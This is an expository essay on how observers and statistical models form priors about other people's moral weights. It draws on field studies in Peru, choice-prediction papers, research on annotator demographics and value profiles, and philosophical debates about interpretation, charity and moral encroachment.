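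Suppose the woman's best guess for the valley's norm is 0.20, with a variance of 0.005, and that she gives a 10% chance to any new valley man belonging to a separate kind of people, such as a sect. She knows nothing about that kind except how weights are distributed among humans in general. If she meets a man with a weight of 0.35, the chance that he belongs to a separate kind rises to 12%, and her guess for the valley moves up by 0.019 on average. For a man with a weight of 0.70, the chance is 33% and the guess moves up by 0.048. For a man with a weight of 1, the chance is 68% and the guess moves up by 0.037. The man with a weight of 1 changes her guess less than the man with a weight of 0.70 because she has more reason to think he isn't typical of the valley.

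An observer who underestimates the valley's variance resists correction much more. If she believes the variance is 0.01, she gives a 97% chance that the man with a weight of 0.70 is a separate case, and her estimate of the valley's norm moves by 0.004. A stereotype is therefore harder to correct when the observer believes that outsiders are all alike. Someone who wants to correct it may do better by showing her several moderately unusual members than one remarkable one, and better still by first showing how much the members differ.

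### Matsigenka and Mestizos in Peru

Partisans in the United States constantly hear about each other from newspapers and politicians, so it is hard to tell what they have learned from contact. Bunce (2020), in *Field evidence for two paths to cross-cultural competence*, studied two peoples in Amazonian Peru who had almost no exposure to each other's norms through the media. The Matsigenka of Tayakome live inside a national park, and the Mestizos, mostly colonists from the Andes, live in two towns just outside it. Bunce and McElreath (2017), in *Interethnic Interaction, Strategic Bargaining Power, and the Dynamics of Cultural Norms*, report that the two peoples seldom intermarry and meet almost entirely through trade, paid work and schooling.

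Bunce lived in these communities for about a year and a half and wrote 14 short questions about subjects such as marriage, inheritance, health care and work. In one, a woman dies and leaves two new pots. One of her daughters already has two pots and the other has none. Three-quarters of the Matsigenka gave both pots to the daughter without any, often explaining that her sister already had pots. Among the Mestizos, 68% gave one to each daughter, typically "so that they don't fight".

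First, 79 Matsigenka and 82 Mestizos gave their own answers. Then 57 of the Matsigenka and 46 of the Mestizos guessed how most people in each group had answered. To encourage serious guesses, Bunce had them draw a random card from a pile of each group's real answers and paid them half a Peruvian sol, about 15 US cents, for every guess that matched.

He analysed the answers with an item-response model, which in its standard form is

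$$P(\text{person } i \text{ gives the first answer to question } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_j(\alpha_i-\beta_j)}}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the person's position on a scale, $\beta_j$ is the question's position on the same scale, and $\gamma_j$ is how sharply the question separates people. The curve is the choice rule from earlier, with a person's position in place of a set of weights. Each person has three positions: one for their own norms, one for their guesses about their own group, and one for their guesses about the other group. The model also estimates how these positions shift with experience, such as having gone to a Mestizo school or employed Matsigenka workers.

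Both peoples guessed their own group's norms more accurately than the other's. The Matsigenka were better than the Mestizos at guessing their own group's norms but worse at guessing the other group's, largely because their guesses about Mestizo health care were so far off. Only some kinds of experience with the other group were associated with better guesses. Matsigenka who had attended Mestizo schools guessed Mestizo norms more accurately. Mestizos who had lived in an indigenous community or employed Matsigenka were also better at guessing Matsigenka norms, but those whose only contact was having indigenous people in their household did no better than those with no such contact.

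The people who guessed well had learned the other group's norms in two ways. Matsigenka who had attended Mestizo schools tended to hold Mestizo norms, and Mestizos who had lived in indigenous communities tended to hold norms closer to those of the Matsigenka. Bunce calls this the *replacement* path. Mestizo employers learned Matsigenka norms but kept their own, which he calls the *supplement* path. One employer told him of his Matsigenka workers, "I let them work in their own way, because their world is different". Bunce connects the difference between the paths to bargaining power. A pupil at a boarding school has to follow the teacher's norms, whereas an employer who is short of labour has to accommodate his workers but deals with fellow Mestizos just as often. Bunce and McElreath had earlier found that Matsigenka who traded with Mestizos or worked for them showed little sign of adopting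 Mestizo norms.

The employers are the clearest evidence that people can use something like a group-specific prior. Someone who has adopted the other group's norms could guess them correctly by projection alone, but an employer who still holds Mestizo norms must have a separate idea of what Matsigenka think. The former pupils also seem to have two norms in mind, because they guessed their fellow Matsigenka's answers about as accurately as other Matsigenka did, even though their own answers had changed.

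Bunce measures inaccuracy by comparing the proportion of people who guess an answer with the proportion who actually give it:

$$D = p\,\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\,\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

where $p$ is the actual proportion and $q$ the proportion of guesses. This *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is zero when the two match. But he asked people what the *majority* thought, and people who know that perfectly should all give the same guess. If 75% of a group give an answer and 99% of guessers name it, the divergence is 0.60. If the guessers toss coins, it is only 0.13.

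This affects his finding that, by his measure, people's least accurate guesses about their own group came from Mestizos on whether a teacher may hit pupils who don't learn. A Mestizo had a 37% chance of approving, but only a 4% chance of guessing that most Mestizos approve. Since most did not approve, 96% of these guesses were right. The measure is more reliable for identifying badly wrong guesses, such as those about health care, than for telling a well-informed group from one whose guesses are mixed.

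The samples behind the two paths are also small. Only 10 Matsigenka guessers had attended a Mestizo school, while 34 Mestizo guessers had employed Matsigenka. Bunce interviewed each person about their norms in a single period and calls his account of the paths tentative. Mestizos who already understood the Matsigenka may have been more willing to hire them, in which case hiring did not teach them much. Settling this would require asking the same people to guess before and after they first go away to school or hire workers.

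## Predicting the judgments of people a model has not seen

Bunce had to infer from people's guesses what they assumed about each other. In a statistical model, researchers choose the prior themselves, so they can measure how much it helps by testing the model's predictions on held-out choices. The difficulty of this test depends on whose choices are held out. Predicting a person's eleventh choice is fairly easy if the model already has data on the first ten. Predicting a stranger's first choice is harder, and harder still if the training data included nobody from the stranger's country.

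Three papers from 2026 compare priors in this way, but for choices about cameras, yogurt, travel, cars, beer and credit cards rather than moral judgments. They are still relevant because most of their models use the same choice rule as the models of moral judgment, with a weight for each feature and a prior over the weights.

### Learning a prior from short records

In a survey about digital cameras, each respondent chose 16 times from a menu of cameras, with the option of taking none. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes*, trained three models on each person's first few choices and used them to predict choices 13 to 16. All three gave each person their own weights on brand, features and price. The first model estimated each person's weights almost entirely separately. The second used a broad, fixed prior shared by everyone, and the third started from that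 prior and revised it using everyone's choices.

The revision works in rounds. In each round, the model computes a posterior for every person, and the average of these posteriors becomes the next prior:

$$p_{t+1}(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_t(w \mid \text{choices of person } i)$$

If the prior already matches the population, averaging the posteriors returns that prior. Shen and colleagues tested the method on five simulators where they knew the true weights. In the simplest one, the learned prior cut the squared error from 0.410 to 0.034, close to the 0.033 error of a model with the true prior. In a simulation of predators and prey, the learned prior cut the error only from 0.569 to 0.371, while the true prior gave 0.006.

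On the camera data, the fixed prior predicted best when the models had seen only a few choices per person, and the learned prior predicted best after nine to twelve. A prior has the most influence when records are short, but the model had to estimate the learned prior from the same respondents, whose records were all equally short. Shen and colleagues suggest that each person's data must contain enough information for the model to learn how far to pull the estimates together.

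Even with the right variances, the normal model from earlier is slow to correct a wrong starting mean when there are few choices per person. Each round closes a share $\lambda$ of the remaining gap to the true mean, where $\lambda$ comes from the pooling formula. If the variance among people is 0.04 and a single choice has a noise variance of 0.36, one choice per person makes $\lambda$ equal to 0.1, and 59% of the original gap remains after five rounds. With nine choices per person, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and only 3% remains.

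The woman from the town is better placed, because she has watched her neighbours for years before a stranger arrives. She can learn a prior from their long records and apply it to the stranger's short one. The camera result is therefore a reason for caution about learning a norm from many people with little data on each, but it doesn't show that a fixed prior is generally better for predicting a new person.

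### One population of yogurt buyers, or several

In *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, Liu and Zhang (2026) used the purchases of 98 consumers who chose repeatedly among four brands of yogurt. They held back each person's last three purchases, 294 in all. Their main benchmark was *hierarchical Bayes*, the usual name in marketing for a model with individual weights and a learned mean and covariance. This form has a single learned norm, but two variants allow for hidden groups in the population.

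They also tested TabPFN, a neural network trained on a vast number of artificial prediction problems. Given a table of past choices, it predicts new ones without further fitting. Its prior is what it learned from the artificial problems, so nobody can read off a mean or a covariance.

| Model | What it can learn from | Correct | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights for everyone | All consumers | 47.6% | 32% |
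| Hierarchical Bayes, one population | All consumers | 74.5% | 48% |
| Hierarchical Bayes, fixed number of groups | All consumers | 73.5% | 48% |
| Hierarchical Bayes, flexible number of groups | All consumers | 73.5% | 48% |
| TabPFN, consumers not identified | All consumers | 48.3% | 33% |
| TabPFN, one consumer at a time | That consumer only | 76.5% | 48% |
| TabPFN, consumers identified | All consumers | 76.2% | 51% |

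The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model assigned to the brand the person bought. By far the largest gain came from letting preferences differ between people. Adding hidden groups did not improve the predictions, either because yogurt buyers don't fall into distinct groups or because 98 people are too few to find them.

Given only one consumer's purchases, TabPFN did about as well as hierarchical Bayes fitted to all 98 consumers. Adding the other consumers' purchases raised the typical probability by about 5%. So once a person has a record, a good prior from elsewhere can replace much of the pooling across people.

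Pooling mattered more for the 31 consumers with the shortest records, who had two to seven purchases left for training. Hierarchical Bayes predicted 62.4% of their 93 test purchases correctly. An older version of TabPFN predicted 52.7% correctly, and 64.5% after further training on the yogurt data. The gain from further training was 11 purchases, so its exact size is uncertain.

Liu and Zhang emphasise that their best version of TabPFN, which also used each brand's price rank, beat hierarchical Bayes. It predicted eight more of the 294 purchases correctly, but they picked it from 37 versions by comparing them on these same purchases, which biases the result in its favour. Five consumers accounted for about 91% of the improvement in log-likelihood. Liu and Zhang think that the normal prior pulls unusual consumers too far towards the average, which is also why Sivill questioned normal distributions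 for moral weights. The concentration of the gain in five consumers fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it.

### Strangers with no record at all

All the people in the camera and yogurt tests had earlier choices in the training data. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) tested predictions about new people. In each of seven datasets, it set aside 100 people and trained a hierarchical model, which learned its norm and covariance from everyone else. The model then predicted what the 100 people would choose before it had seen any of their choices.

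Other priors tested use nobody's past choices. One is centred on zero for every weight. For another, a language model estimates the trade-offs a person would make, such as how many francs a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour, and a formula converts the estimates into weights. At 30 francs an hour, one minute counts as much as half a franc. A language-model prior that uses only the task description counts here as a fixed common prior with an informed centre.

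The researchers ran both the language-model prior and the learned norm with and without the person's traits, such as age and income. The learned norm with traits resembles a group-specific prior because its centre shifts with them, though its covariance stays the same for everyone. The table shows the percentage of first choices that each prior predicted correctly.

| Choices | Centred on zero | Language model | Language model with traits | Learned norm | Learned norm with traits |
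|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity trips | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| London trips | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Cars, United States | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.1 | 74.5 |

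The learned norm beat the zero-centred prior by 11 to 50 percentage points, so a norm learned from other people's choices can be very useful for predicting a stranger's judgments. The zero-centred prior is a weak baseline, as it was in Kim and colleagues' Moral Machine test. The language-model prior is a fairer baseline, and it closed 43% to 75% of that gap, depending on the dataset, without using anyone's choices.

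However, a small survey was enough to overtake the language-model prior. Arcanjo and colleagues fitted the hierarchical model with traits to samples of different sizes and found that it matched the prior's log-loss ($-\ln p$) with about 6 to 38 people. An informed guess about the average is therefore most useful when almost no one has been surveyed.

Knowing a person's traits improved the learned norm by less than two points in five of the datasets, but by 7 to 8 points for London trips and beer. The traits for London trips included whether a person had a driving licence, a car in the household or a free travel pass. Those for beer included how often a person bought it, what they usually paid and which kind they preferred. These facts describe what people can do and what they have done before, so the gains are not good evidence that people of different ages or sexes have different tastes.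 For credit cards, where the traits were only age, gender and income, the gain was 0.4 points.

The same traits made the language-model prior less accurate in four datasets. For credit cards, the 3.2-point drop was statistically significant. The language model may have exaggerated how much age, gender and income reveal about a customer, much as Graham and colleagues' participants exaggerated how much politics reveals about a person's morals.

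#### Swapping the centre and the covariance

Arcanjo and colleagues also paired the centre of each prior with the covariance of the other. The language-model prior gives every weight the same spread and assumes no correlations, while the hierarchical model learns the spreads and correlations from other people. The exchange showed which part of a prior matters at each stage, most clearly in the results for credit cards.

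| Centre | Covariance | Correct before any choices | Correct after 11 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Equal, uncorrelated | 62.7% | 70.9% |
| Language model | Learned | 63.7% | 77.5% |
| Learned | Equal, uncorrelated | 74.3% | 75.4% |
| Learned | Learned | 74.1% | 77.9% |

Before the first choice, accuracy depended almost entirely on the prior's centre. After 11 choices, a model with a poor centre and a learned covariance did better than one with a good centre and a plain covariance. The covariance determines how far the model revises each weight and which other weights it revises at the same time. Replacing the plain covariance with the learned one helped less in the other datasets. The learned covariance also includes how widely people differ on each weight, so the experiment does not separate the effect of that variation from the effect of correlations between weights.

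For the woman and the valley man, this would mean that the valley's norm matters most when they first meet, and the valley's pattern of variation matters more as she gets to know him. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the covariance is learned from the wrong group, because the new people always came from the same population as the survey.

### Demographic labels and individual records

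Judging whether a remark is offensive or a conversation is safe is closer to moral judgment than choosing a beer is. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which people rated texts for offensiveness, safety, politeness, intimacy and sentiment. The data contain 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, all in the United States. They trained a language model to predict each person's rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the person's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an identification number, or both.

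The data were divided in two ways. In the first, the model was tested on new texts, but the same people could appear in training and testing. Demographic labels improved its predictions on all five tasks. Each person's identification number improved them much more, and adding the labels to the number made no substantial difference. In the second division, the people in the test were new, and adding the labels to the text barely improved the predictions.

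The first test was misleading because a combination of age, gender, race and education often identifies one person. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the labels greatly improved predictions for people with a unique combination, but gave no consistent improvement for people with a common one. The model had mostly used the labels to identify individuals and had learned little about how groups differ.

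Some algebra shows how easily this happens. Suppose that the labels have nothing to do with people's values. A learner knows the exact weights of the $k$ people who share a profile and uses their average to predict the weight of someone with that profile. The expected squared error is

$$\text{one of the } k \text{ people: } \sigma^2\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right) \qquad \text{a new person: } \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right)$$

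With $\sigma^2$ at 0.03 and a known overall mean, ignoring the profiles gives an error of 0.030 in both cases.

| People sharing the profile | Error for one of them | Error for a new person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.033 |

These useless labels would appear to improve predictions if the model were tested on people it was trained on, especially when each profile belongs to only one person, but a test on new people would show that the labels make predictions worse. A model with a layered prior could avoid most of this harm by learning from the data that people with the same profile are no more alike than other people.

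Earlier work had found similar results. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, published in 2025, describes an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. But Orlikowski and colleagues discuss a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic information improved predictions of individual ratings, while raters' identification numbers made them worse.

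Labels may also matter for particular questions even if they add little on average. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) cites evidence that LGBTQ people tend to find homophobic content more toxic than others do. If only one text in fifty attacks a given group, even a large difference in how people judge those texts will barely change a model's overall score. Knowing a person's group could still help predict how they will judge such a text.

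These results provide no evidence about national norms, since everyone in the five datasets lived in one country. They also concern how people perceive texts, and two people who disagree about whether an email is polite may have the same moral weights.

### Types inferred from a person's answers

A model can also infer groups from the answers themselves, as the mixture model does with its hidden groups. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared such groups with demographic ones. They used six datasets and drew their main conclusions from the four largest, which cover political opinions, hate speech, the toxicity of chatbot conversations, and moral judgments. For each dataset, they trained a language model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

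For a new rater, the model received either no information, the person's demographics, some of the person's own earlier ratings, or a *value profile*. A value profile is a short description in plain language, such as "High tolerance for offensive language", which another language model writes after reading those earlier ratings. The amount of useful information in the profile, as a share of the information in the ratings, is

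$$\frac{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{profile}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{ratings}}}$$

where each $L$ is the log-loss on the person's other ratings. This share was over 70% in all four datasets. A person's own ratings were the best guide overall. Demographics brought small gains that were mostly not significant, except in the survey of political opinions, where they did better than the value profiles because they included political affiliation. Combining demographics with profiles generally worked best, so the two contain partly different information.

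Next, Sorensen and colleagues sorted the raters into types and gave each type one value profile. With two types, the model kept 60% of the useful information for toxicity ratings and 51% for political opinions. With eight, it did about as well as with a separate profile for each person. Types were less useful for hate speech and moral judgments. In the three datasets with demographic information, a few types predicted better than the best single demographic grouping, which was country for toxicity, religiosity for hate speech and ideology for political opinions.

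The types for political opinions largely matched the division between liberals and conservatives, although the model was not given anyone's politics. The types for toxicity were spread almost evenly across all the demographic groups. A learner can therefore discover whether familiar social categories matter for a particular kind of judgment.

The comparison gives the types an advantage, however, because the model needs some of the new person's ratings to assign a type, while demographics are available before the first answer. Types speed up learning about a new person, but they don't help with the first prediction. Suppose half of all people call a typical borderline remark toxic 30% of the time and the other half 70% of the time. For a new person, the model can only predict 50%. If that person calls one such remark toxic, the chance that they belong to the stricter type rises to 70%, and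 the prediction for the next remark rises to 58%. After three such answers, the figures are 93% and 67%.

Value profiles also leave out uncertainty. Sorensen and colleagues warn that several different values could explain the same ratings, and that the language model may pick one arbitrarily. Someone who rates an insult to a politician as harmless may value free speech, dislike the politician or not mind rude language. A Bayesian learner would assign a probability to each explanation, whereas a profile may include only one.

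Each "rater" in the dataset of moral judgments is a value, a right or a duty rather than a person, and the data record how each one bears on a situation. The model's success there shows that it can learn what follows from a principle, such as individual liberty. It is no evidence about how moral weights vary among people, even though this dataset sounds the most relevant of the four.

Researchers have tried similar methods on *reward models*, which predict the chatbot answers that people will prefer. In Sorensen and colleagues' data on chat preferences, the types included people who like simple answers and people who like nuanced ones. That dataset has only about 8,000 ratings from 1,400 people, and the results were too noisy for firm conclusions. Arcanjo and colleagues note that recent methods for personalising such predictions learn from earlier users what preferences have in common, so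 they require data on the choices of comparable people on a comparable task. An outsider may not be comparable to those earlier users.

### People from groups outside the training data

None of the tests by Arcanjo, Orlikowski, Sorensen and their colleagues held out an entire group. The unseen people came from the same surveys as the training data, and a random split nearly always puts members of every sizeable group in both the training and test sets. If a dataset includes 20 people from a country and the researchers put a random half of all raters in the test set, the chance that all 20 are in the test set is about one in a million.

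This matters because the same prior can help with new people from known groups and hurt with people from new ones. In the woman's example, using a known country's norm instead of the human average lowers the expected squared error for a stranger from 0.04 to 0.03. For a stranger from a new country, a model that has to borrow the norm of some other country at random has an error of

$$\sigma^2 + 2T = 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05$$

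The group norms therefore look 25% better than the human average in the first test and 25% worse in the second. A layered prior would use the human average for the new country and avoid the drop in accuracy. A researcher who only tests people from known groups can't distinguish the layered prior from the group norms.

The test questions can also be too familiar to the model. In Orlikowski and colleagues' test on new people, the same texts could appear in training with other people's ratings, so a model could learn the average response to each text as a kind of norm. People from a country with different norms might respond quite differently, and so might the same people to new texts.

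The car surveys used by Arcanjo and colleagues could be used to test predictions for an unseen group. In these surveys, 384 buyers in the United States and 448 in three Chinese cities answered the same kinds of questions, but the researchers fitted a separate model to each country. A transfer test would train a model on the American buyers and predict the Chinese buyers' choices, then reveal the choices of one, three and nine Chinese buyers to see how quickly learning a new group norm improves the predictions. The test would still be about cars rather than moral judgments, and two countries are too few to estimate how much countries differ, so the model would have to assume it.

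For judgments closer to morality, Orlikowski and colleagues point to a newer dataset on offensiveness that covers several cultures. Researchers could leave out one country at a time, train on the rest and score the predictions for people from the missing country. As with the Moral Machine data, they would need to score the first person from that country separately, because the layered prior only has an advantage from the second person onward.

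## Philosophical arguments about assuming that others are like us

Predictive tests use choices as evidence about values, but choices also depend on beliefs. Suppose the woman from the town sees the valley man refuse to help a stranger. Helping would have lowered his welfare by 10 units and, if it worked, raised the stranger's by 40. He may care little about strangers, or he may have expected his help to fail. In the 1970s, several philosophers argued that we cannot tell such explanations apart without first assuming that other people are to some extent like us.

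### Why an interpreter has to assume something

Let $r$ be the weight the man puts on a unit of the stranger's welfare, relative to his own, and let $p$ be the probability he assigns to his help working. Ignoring noise, he helps when $40\,p\,r > 10$, or $p\,r > 0.25$. His refusal is equally consistent with $r = 0.5$ and $p = 0.4$ as with $r = 0.2$ and $p = 1$. More choices of this kind would reveal the product $pr$, but not his belief $p$ and his weight $r$ separately.

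The woman could watch him make a choice where success is certain, such as whether to hand over bread, but that helps only if she assumes that he, like her, believes bread feeds people. She could also ask him, but if she doesn't know his language, she has to work out what his words mean from what he says, which also depends on what he believes. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe this circle in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, along with the American philosopher Donald Davidson's solution, which is to find "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied".

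The argument is that people act on beliefs and values together, so any record of behaviour fits many pairs of the two. To choose between these pairs, an interpreter has to assume something in advance about the person's beliefs or values. The only beliefs and values she can sensibly start from are ones she thinks correct, or ones she would have had in the other person's place.

Davidson's *principle of charity* follows the last step closely. The interpreter looks for an account on which the other person is consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good" (quoted in Lewis, 1974, *Radical Interpretation*). The interpreter judges what is true and good by their own opinions. Davidson meant the principle to cover desires as well as beliefs. Myers (2020) explains in *Finding Value in Davidson* that Davidson thought a theory of interpretation must work out beliefs, meanings and desires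 at the same time.

Richard Grandy's *principle of humanity*, from *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973), makes more allowance for circumstances than the principle of charity does. MDWiki's *Principle of humanity* explains, quoting Daniel Dennett, that the interpreter attributes to a person the attitudes "one supposes one would have oneself in those circumstances". For example, a man who has only ever seen the local healer succeed might trust her with his sick child. Crude charity would credit him with the interpreter's own, better informed opinion of the healer. Under the principle of humanity, he is making a mistake the interpreter would have made in his place, and he wants the same thing for his child as the interpreter would.

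Lewis builds this allowance into the principle of charity. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and asks how those facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. His improved version of the principle requires a common way of reasoning that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. It also requires a common system of "basic intrinsic values" that, combined with each person's beliefs, would produce roughly that person's desires. A separate principle requires Karl's actions to be the best available to him, given his beliefs and desires.

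McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that ascribing beliefs requires charity. He argues that if it did, traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds would not even arise, which he considers absurd. But Avramides (2025), in *Charity Goes Deep*, maintains that charity is "not optional". McGinn objects to the claim that interpretation must find people largely right. His objection is much weaker against the third step, which only requires the interpreter to assume something.

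### How much likeness the argument needs

The woman does not have to assume that the man's values are identical to hers. Suppose she expects him to give strangers a weight of 0.5 and to think that help works 80% of the time, so that $pr$ should be 0.40. From many choices, she learns that it is 0.10. If her uncertainty about $p$ and $r$ takes the form of independent bell curves on a logarithmic scale, with variances $V_p$ and $V_r$, her best estimate of his weight is

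$$\ln \hat r = \ln 0.5 - \frac{V_r}{V_r+V_p}\,\ln\frac{0.40}{0.10}$$

She divides the surprise between his beliefs and his values according to how widely she thinks each one varies.

| What she assumes about other people | Chance he gives to help working | His weight on strangers |
|---|---|---|
| They all have her values | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Values and beliefs vary equally | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| The variance of values is three times that of beliefs | 0.57 | 0.18 |
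| They all have her beliefs | 0.80 | 0.13 |

Every row is a possible interpretation. An observer who assumes that everyone shares her values must attribute all differences in behaviour to factual mistakes, so she sees the man as badly misinformed. If she instead assumes that everyone shares her beliefs, she sees him as callous. The argument from interpretation rules out unlimited uncertainty about both values and beliefs, but it does not determine which row she should use.

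The argument does support some shared structure. The woman has to assume that the man's choices follow from his beliefs and values in roughly the way hers do. All the models of moral choice include this assumption when they apply the same choice rule to everyone. She also needs a list of things he might care about. If it left out "kin", she would have to explain his gifts to his brothers in some other way. People can share this rationality and these kinds of value but still give the values very different weights.

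Lewis does not go as far as assuming shared weights. He says that "approximately" is important in his principle because training can change a person's basic values as well as his opinions. For example, Karl may or may not have learned to like raw eel. If common sense included an account of what training does, Lewis would add it to the principle. Otherwise, he recommends ignoring these effects but not applying the principle too strictly.

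A layered prior is one way to include them. The human average represents the common values, and the variation around it represents the effects of training. If people in the same valley have similar upbringings, they will share part of that variation, and the between-group variance $T$ measures the shared part. Lewis doesn't say that training differs between groups, so his principle fits a single learned norm just as well. It fits a group-specific prior worst, because that prior has no link between groups. Under that prior, $V_r$ would have no limit for the first visitor from an unknown country, so the woman would attribute every surprise to strange values.

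Lewis asks what makes it true that Karl has certain values. He says he is not asking how anyone could find out, so his principle is not advice about which prior to use. But he adds that a real observer faces all the same problems with less information.

Nine years later, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) decided that he had treated Karl too much in isolation. If a mass-produced calculator has a defect, we still say which number is in its memory by looking at what the same internal state does in normal calculators of that model. Similarly, the correct interpretation of Karl comes from the scheme that works best for his kind, even if it works less well for him. Two people can fit the same scheme and want opposite things, so this is not an argument for shared weights. Lewis also concedes that Karl belongs to both broader and narrower kinds, that it may be unclear which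 one is relevant, and that Karl's attitudes may then be partly indeterminate. Anyone who uses group norms also has to decide which of a person's groups is relevant.

### Disagreement and different concepts

An interpreter also has to decide whether a foreigner who calls an act "permissible" disagrees with her or means something else by the word. In *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery*, Dogramaci (2021) imagines an Aztec who thinks it permissible to cut out the heart of a human sacrifice, and an ancient Egyptian who permits only sacrifices that leave the heart in the body. If they disagree, at least one is wrong. If all moral communities disagree like this and none has better evidence than the rest, most of them are wrong, and ours probably is too. Dogramaci calls this predicament a moral lottery and thinks the right theory of interpretation can get us out of it.

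Dogramaci separates two versions of charity. On the first, the correct interpretation of a person is, within certain limits, the one that makes most of their beliefs true. He finds this idea in Gilbert Harman's and Sharon Street's arguments for *relativism*, the view that an act is right or wrong only relative to a moral framework. On this view, the Aztec and the Egyptian can both be right, each relative to his own framework. *Foundations for Moral Relativism* describes the same view with a modern case. The Kikuyu say that there is nothing wrong with female circumcision, and the Mbuti say that there is. Both may be speaking the truth about what is wrong for their own people, although they disagree about how to treat young women.

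Dogramaci accepts that what both sides say may be true but rejects relativism. He thinks the two communities have different concepts of permission, neither of which refers to a framework, and that each applies its own concept correctly. He finds this much easier to accept than relativism, since Street has to say that a perfectly consistent Caligula has no reason to stop torturing people. People within a community share one concept and can misapply it, so a racist congressman does not become right by using the word in his own way.

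The second version of charity maximises rationality instead of truth. Robbie Williams has used it to argue that rival communities usually share a concept and so disagree. He supposes, for illustration, that Kant's theory of ethics is true. Sally blames people for whatever she judges to be wrong, and she has concluded after careful thought that acts are wrong when they fail to maximise pleasure. The best interpretation is that she means what we mean by "wrong" and has made a reasonable mistake. Suzy moves directly from "this does not maximise pleasure" to "this is wrong", without a theory, and it is unclear whether she has our concept. Williams thinks that ordinary moral error resembles Sally's. Dogramaci replies that hardly anyone reasons as Sally does, and that a person who eats a pork chop has not first consulted a theory that permits it. He admits that this is an empirical question and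 relies on common sense to answer it.

This dispute does not affect an observer who estimates weights only from what people do. If the valley man gives kin a weight of 0.20, he does so whatever he means by "wrong". The dispute does matter for a learner that also uses moral judgments, like the one built by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. If two communities use "wrong" for different things, a learner that pools their verdicts is combining answers to different questions. Dogramaci also says that the boundaries of moral communities are hard to specify, which weakens his solution, because those boundaries determine whether a reformer disagrees with her neighbours or merely uses a different concept.

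#### From what people value to what is right

Priors describe what people value, not what is right, so no survey of moral weights could by itself refute relativism or universalism, the belief in a single true morality. Even if every people on Earth gave kin a weight of 0.30, a relativist could say that their frameworks happened to coincide. Drawing a conclusion about morality from the distribution of values requires a further premise about how good people are at discovering what is right. Consensus, which people often treat as evidence of moral truth, is good evidence only if those who agree had some way of finding that truth.

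Harman offers such a premise when he argues that relativism best explains why some moral disagreements cannot be rationally resolved. Dogramaci's alternative shows that the same diversity is compatible with non-relative moral truths.

Davidson argued in the other direction, from charity about desires to objective values. *Davidson on the Objectivity of Values and Reasons* concludes that his argument falls short of genuine moral realism. One simple reason to doubt any argument of this form is that an interpreter who must see other people as lovers of what she considers good will find that they agree with her on a good deal, whatever her own values are. The agreement comes partly from her method, so it cannot show that her values are correct.

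### One applicant and two decisions

Even an accurate group norm may be the wrong thing to use when judging a person. Suppose a committee in the valley needs someone to hand out relief money. To avoid anyone who would favour his relatives, it appoints only applicants whose estimated weight on kin is below 0.25. A townsman and a valley man apply, each with one relevant choice on record and a reading of 0.10. With the earlier figures and the correct norm for each group, the committee estimates the townsman's weight at 0.271 and the valley man's at 0.157. It rejects the townsman and appoints the valley man, although their records are identical. A townsman would need a reading below 0.05 to be appointed, while a valley man would need only a reading below 0.32.

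The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, even if the statistics behind it are sound. On this view, the townsman has a complaint if the committee believes that he favours his relatives, even if it never acts on that belief. Sarah Moss defends *moral encroachment*, the thesis that moral considerations help determine whether an opinion is justified. She holds that someone who judges a person from statistics about a group should often keep in mind that this person may be an exception. Her version also covers opinions about probabilities, so it still applies if the committee thinks only that the townsman would *probably* favour his family.

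Georgi Gardiner replies, as an evidentialist, that only evidence determines what it is rational to believe. If something is wrong with a belief about a person, either the evidence does not support it or the fault lies elsewhere, for example in how the believer looked for evidence or treats the person. Both problems apply to the committee. About 43% of townsmen with this record have a weight below 0.25, so the evidence supports only an estimate with a wide margin of error, not the outright belief that this man is unsuitable. The committee also decided on the basis of a single past choice when it could have looked for another.

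The evidentialist reply seems right about the estimate. If the committee lowered it out of respect for the townsman, it would be less accurate on average, and that inaccuracy might harm him in the next decision. But Basu and Moss are right that the townsman has a complaint, and the committee can address it by looking at more of his choices. If it ignores where applicants come from, uses the true human distribution for everyone, and looks at two past choices instead of one, its expected squared error for townspeople is 0.0133, compared with 0.0171 when it uses the town's norm and one choice. In this example, seeing a second choice improves the estimate more than knowing the applicant's group does. A real committee might also have an exaggerated idea of the town's norm, as American partisans do of each other's morals.

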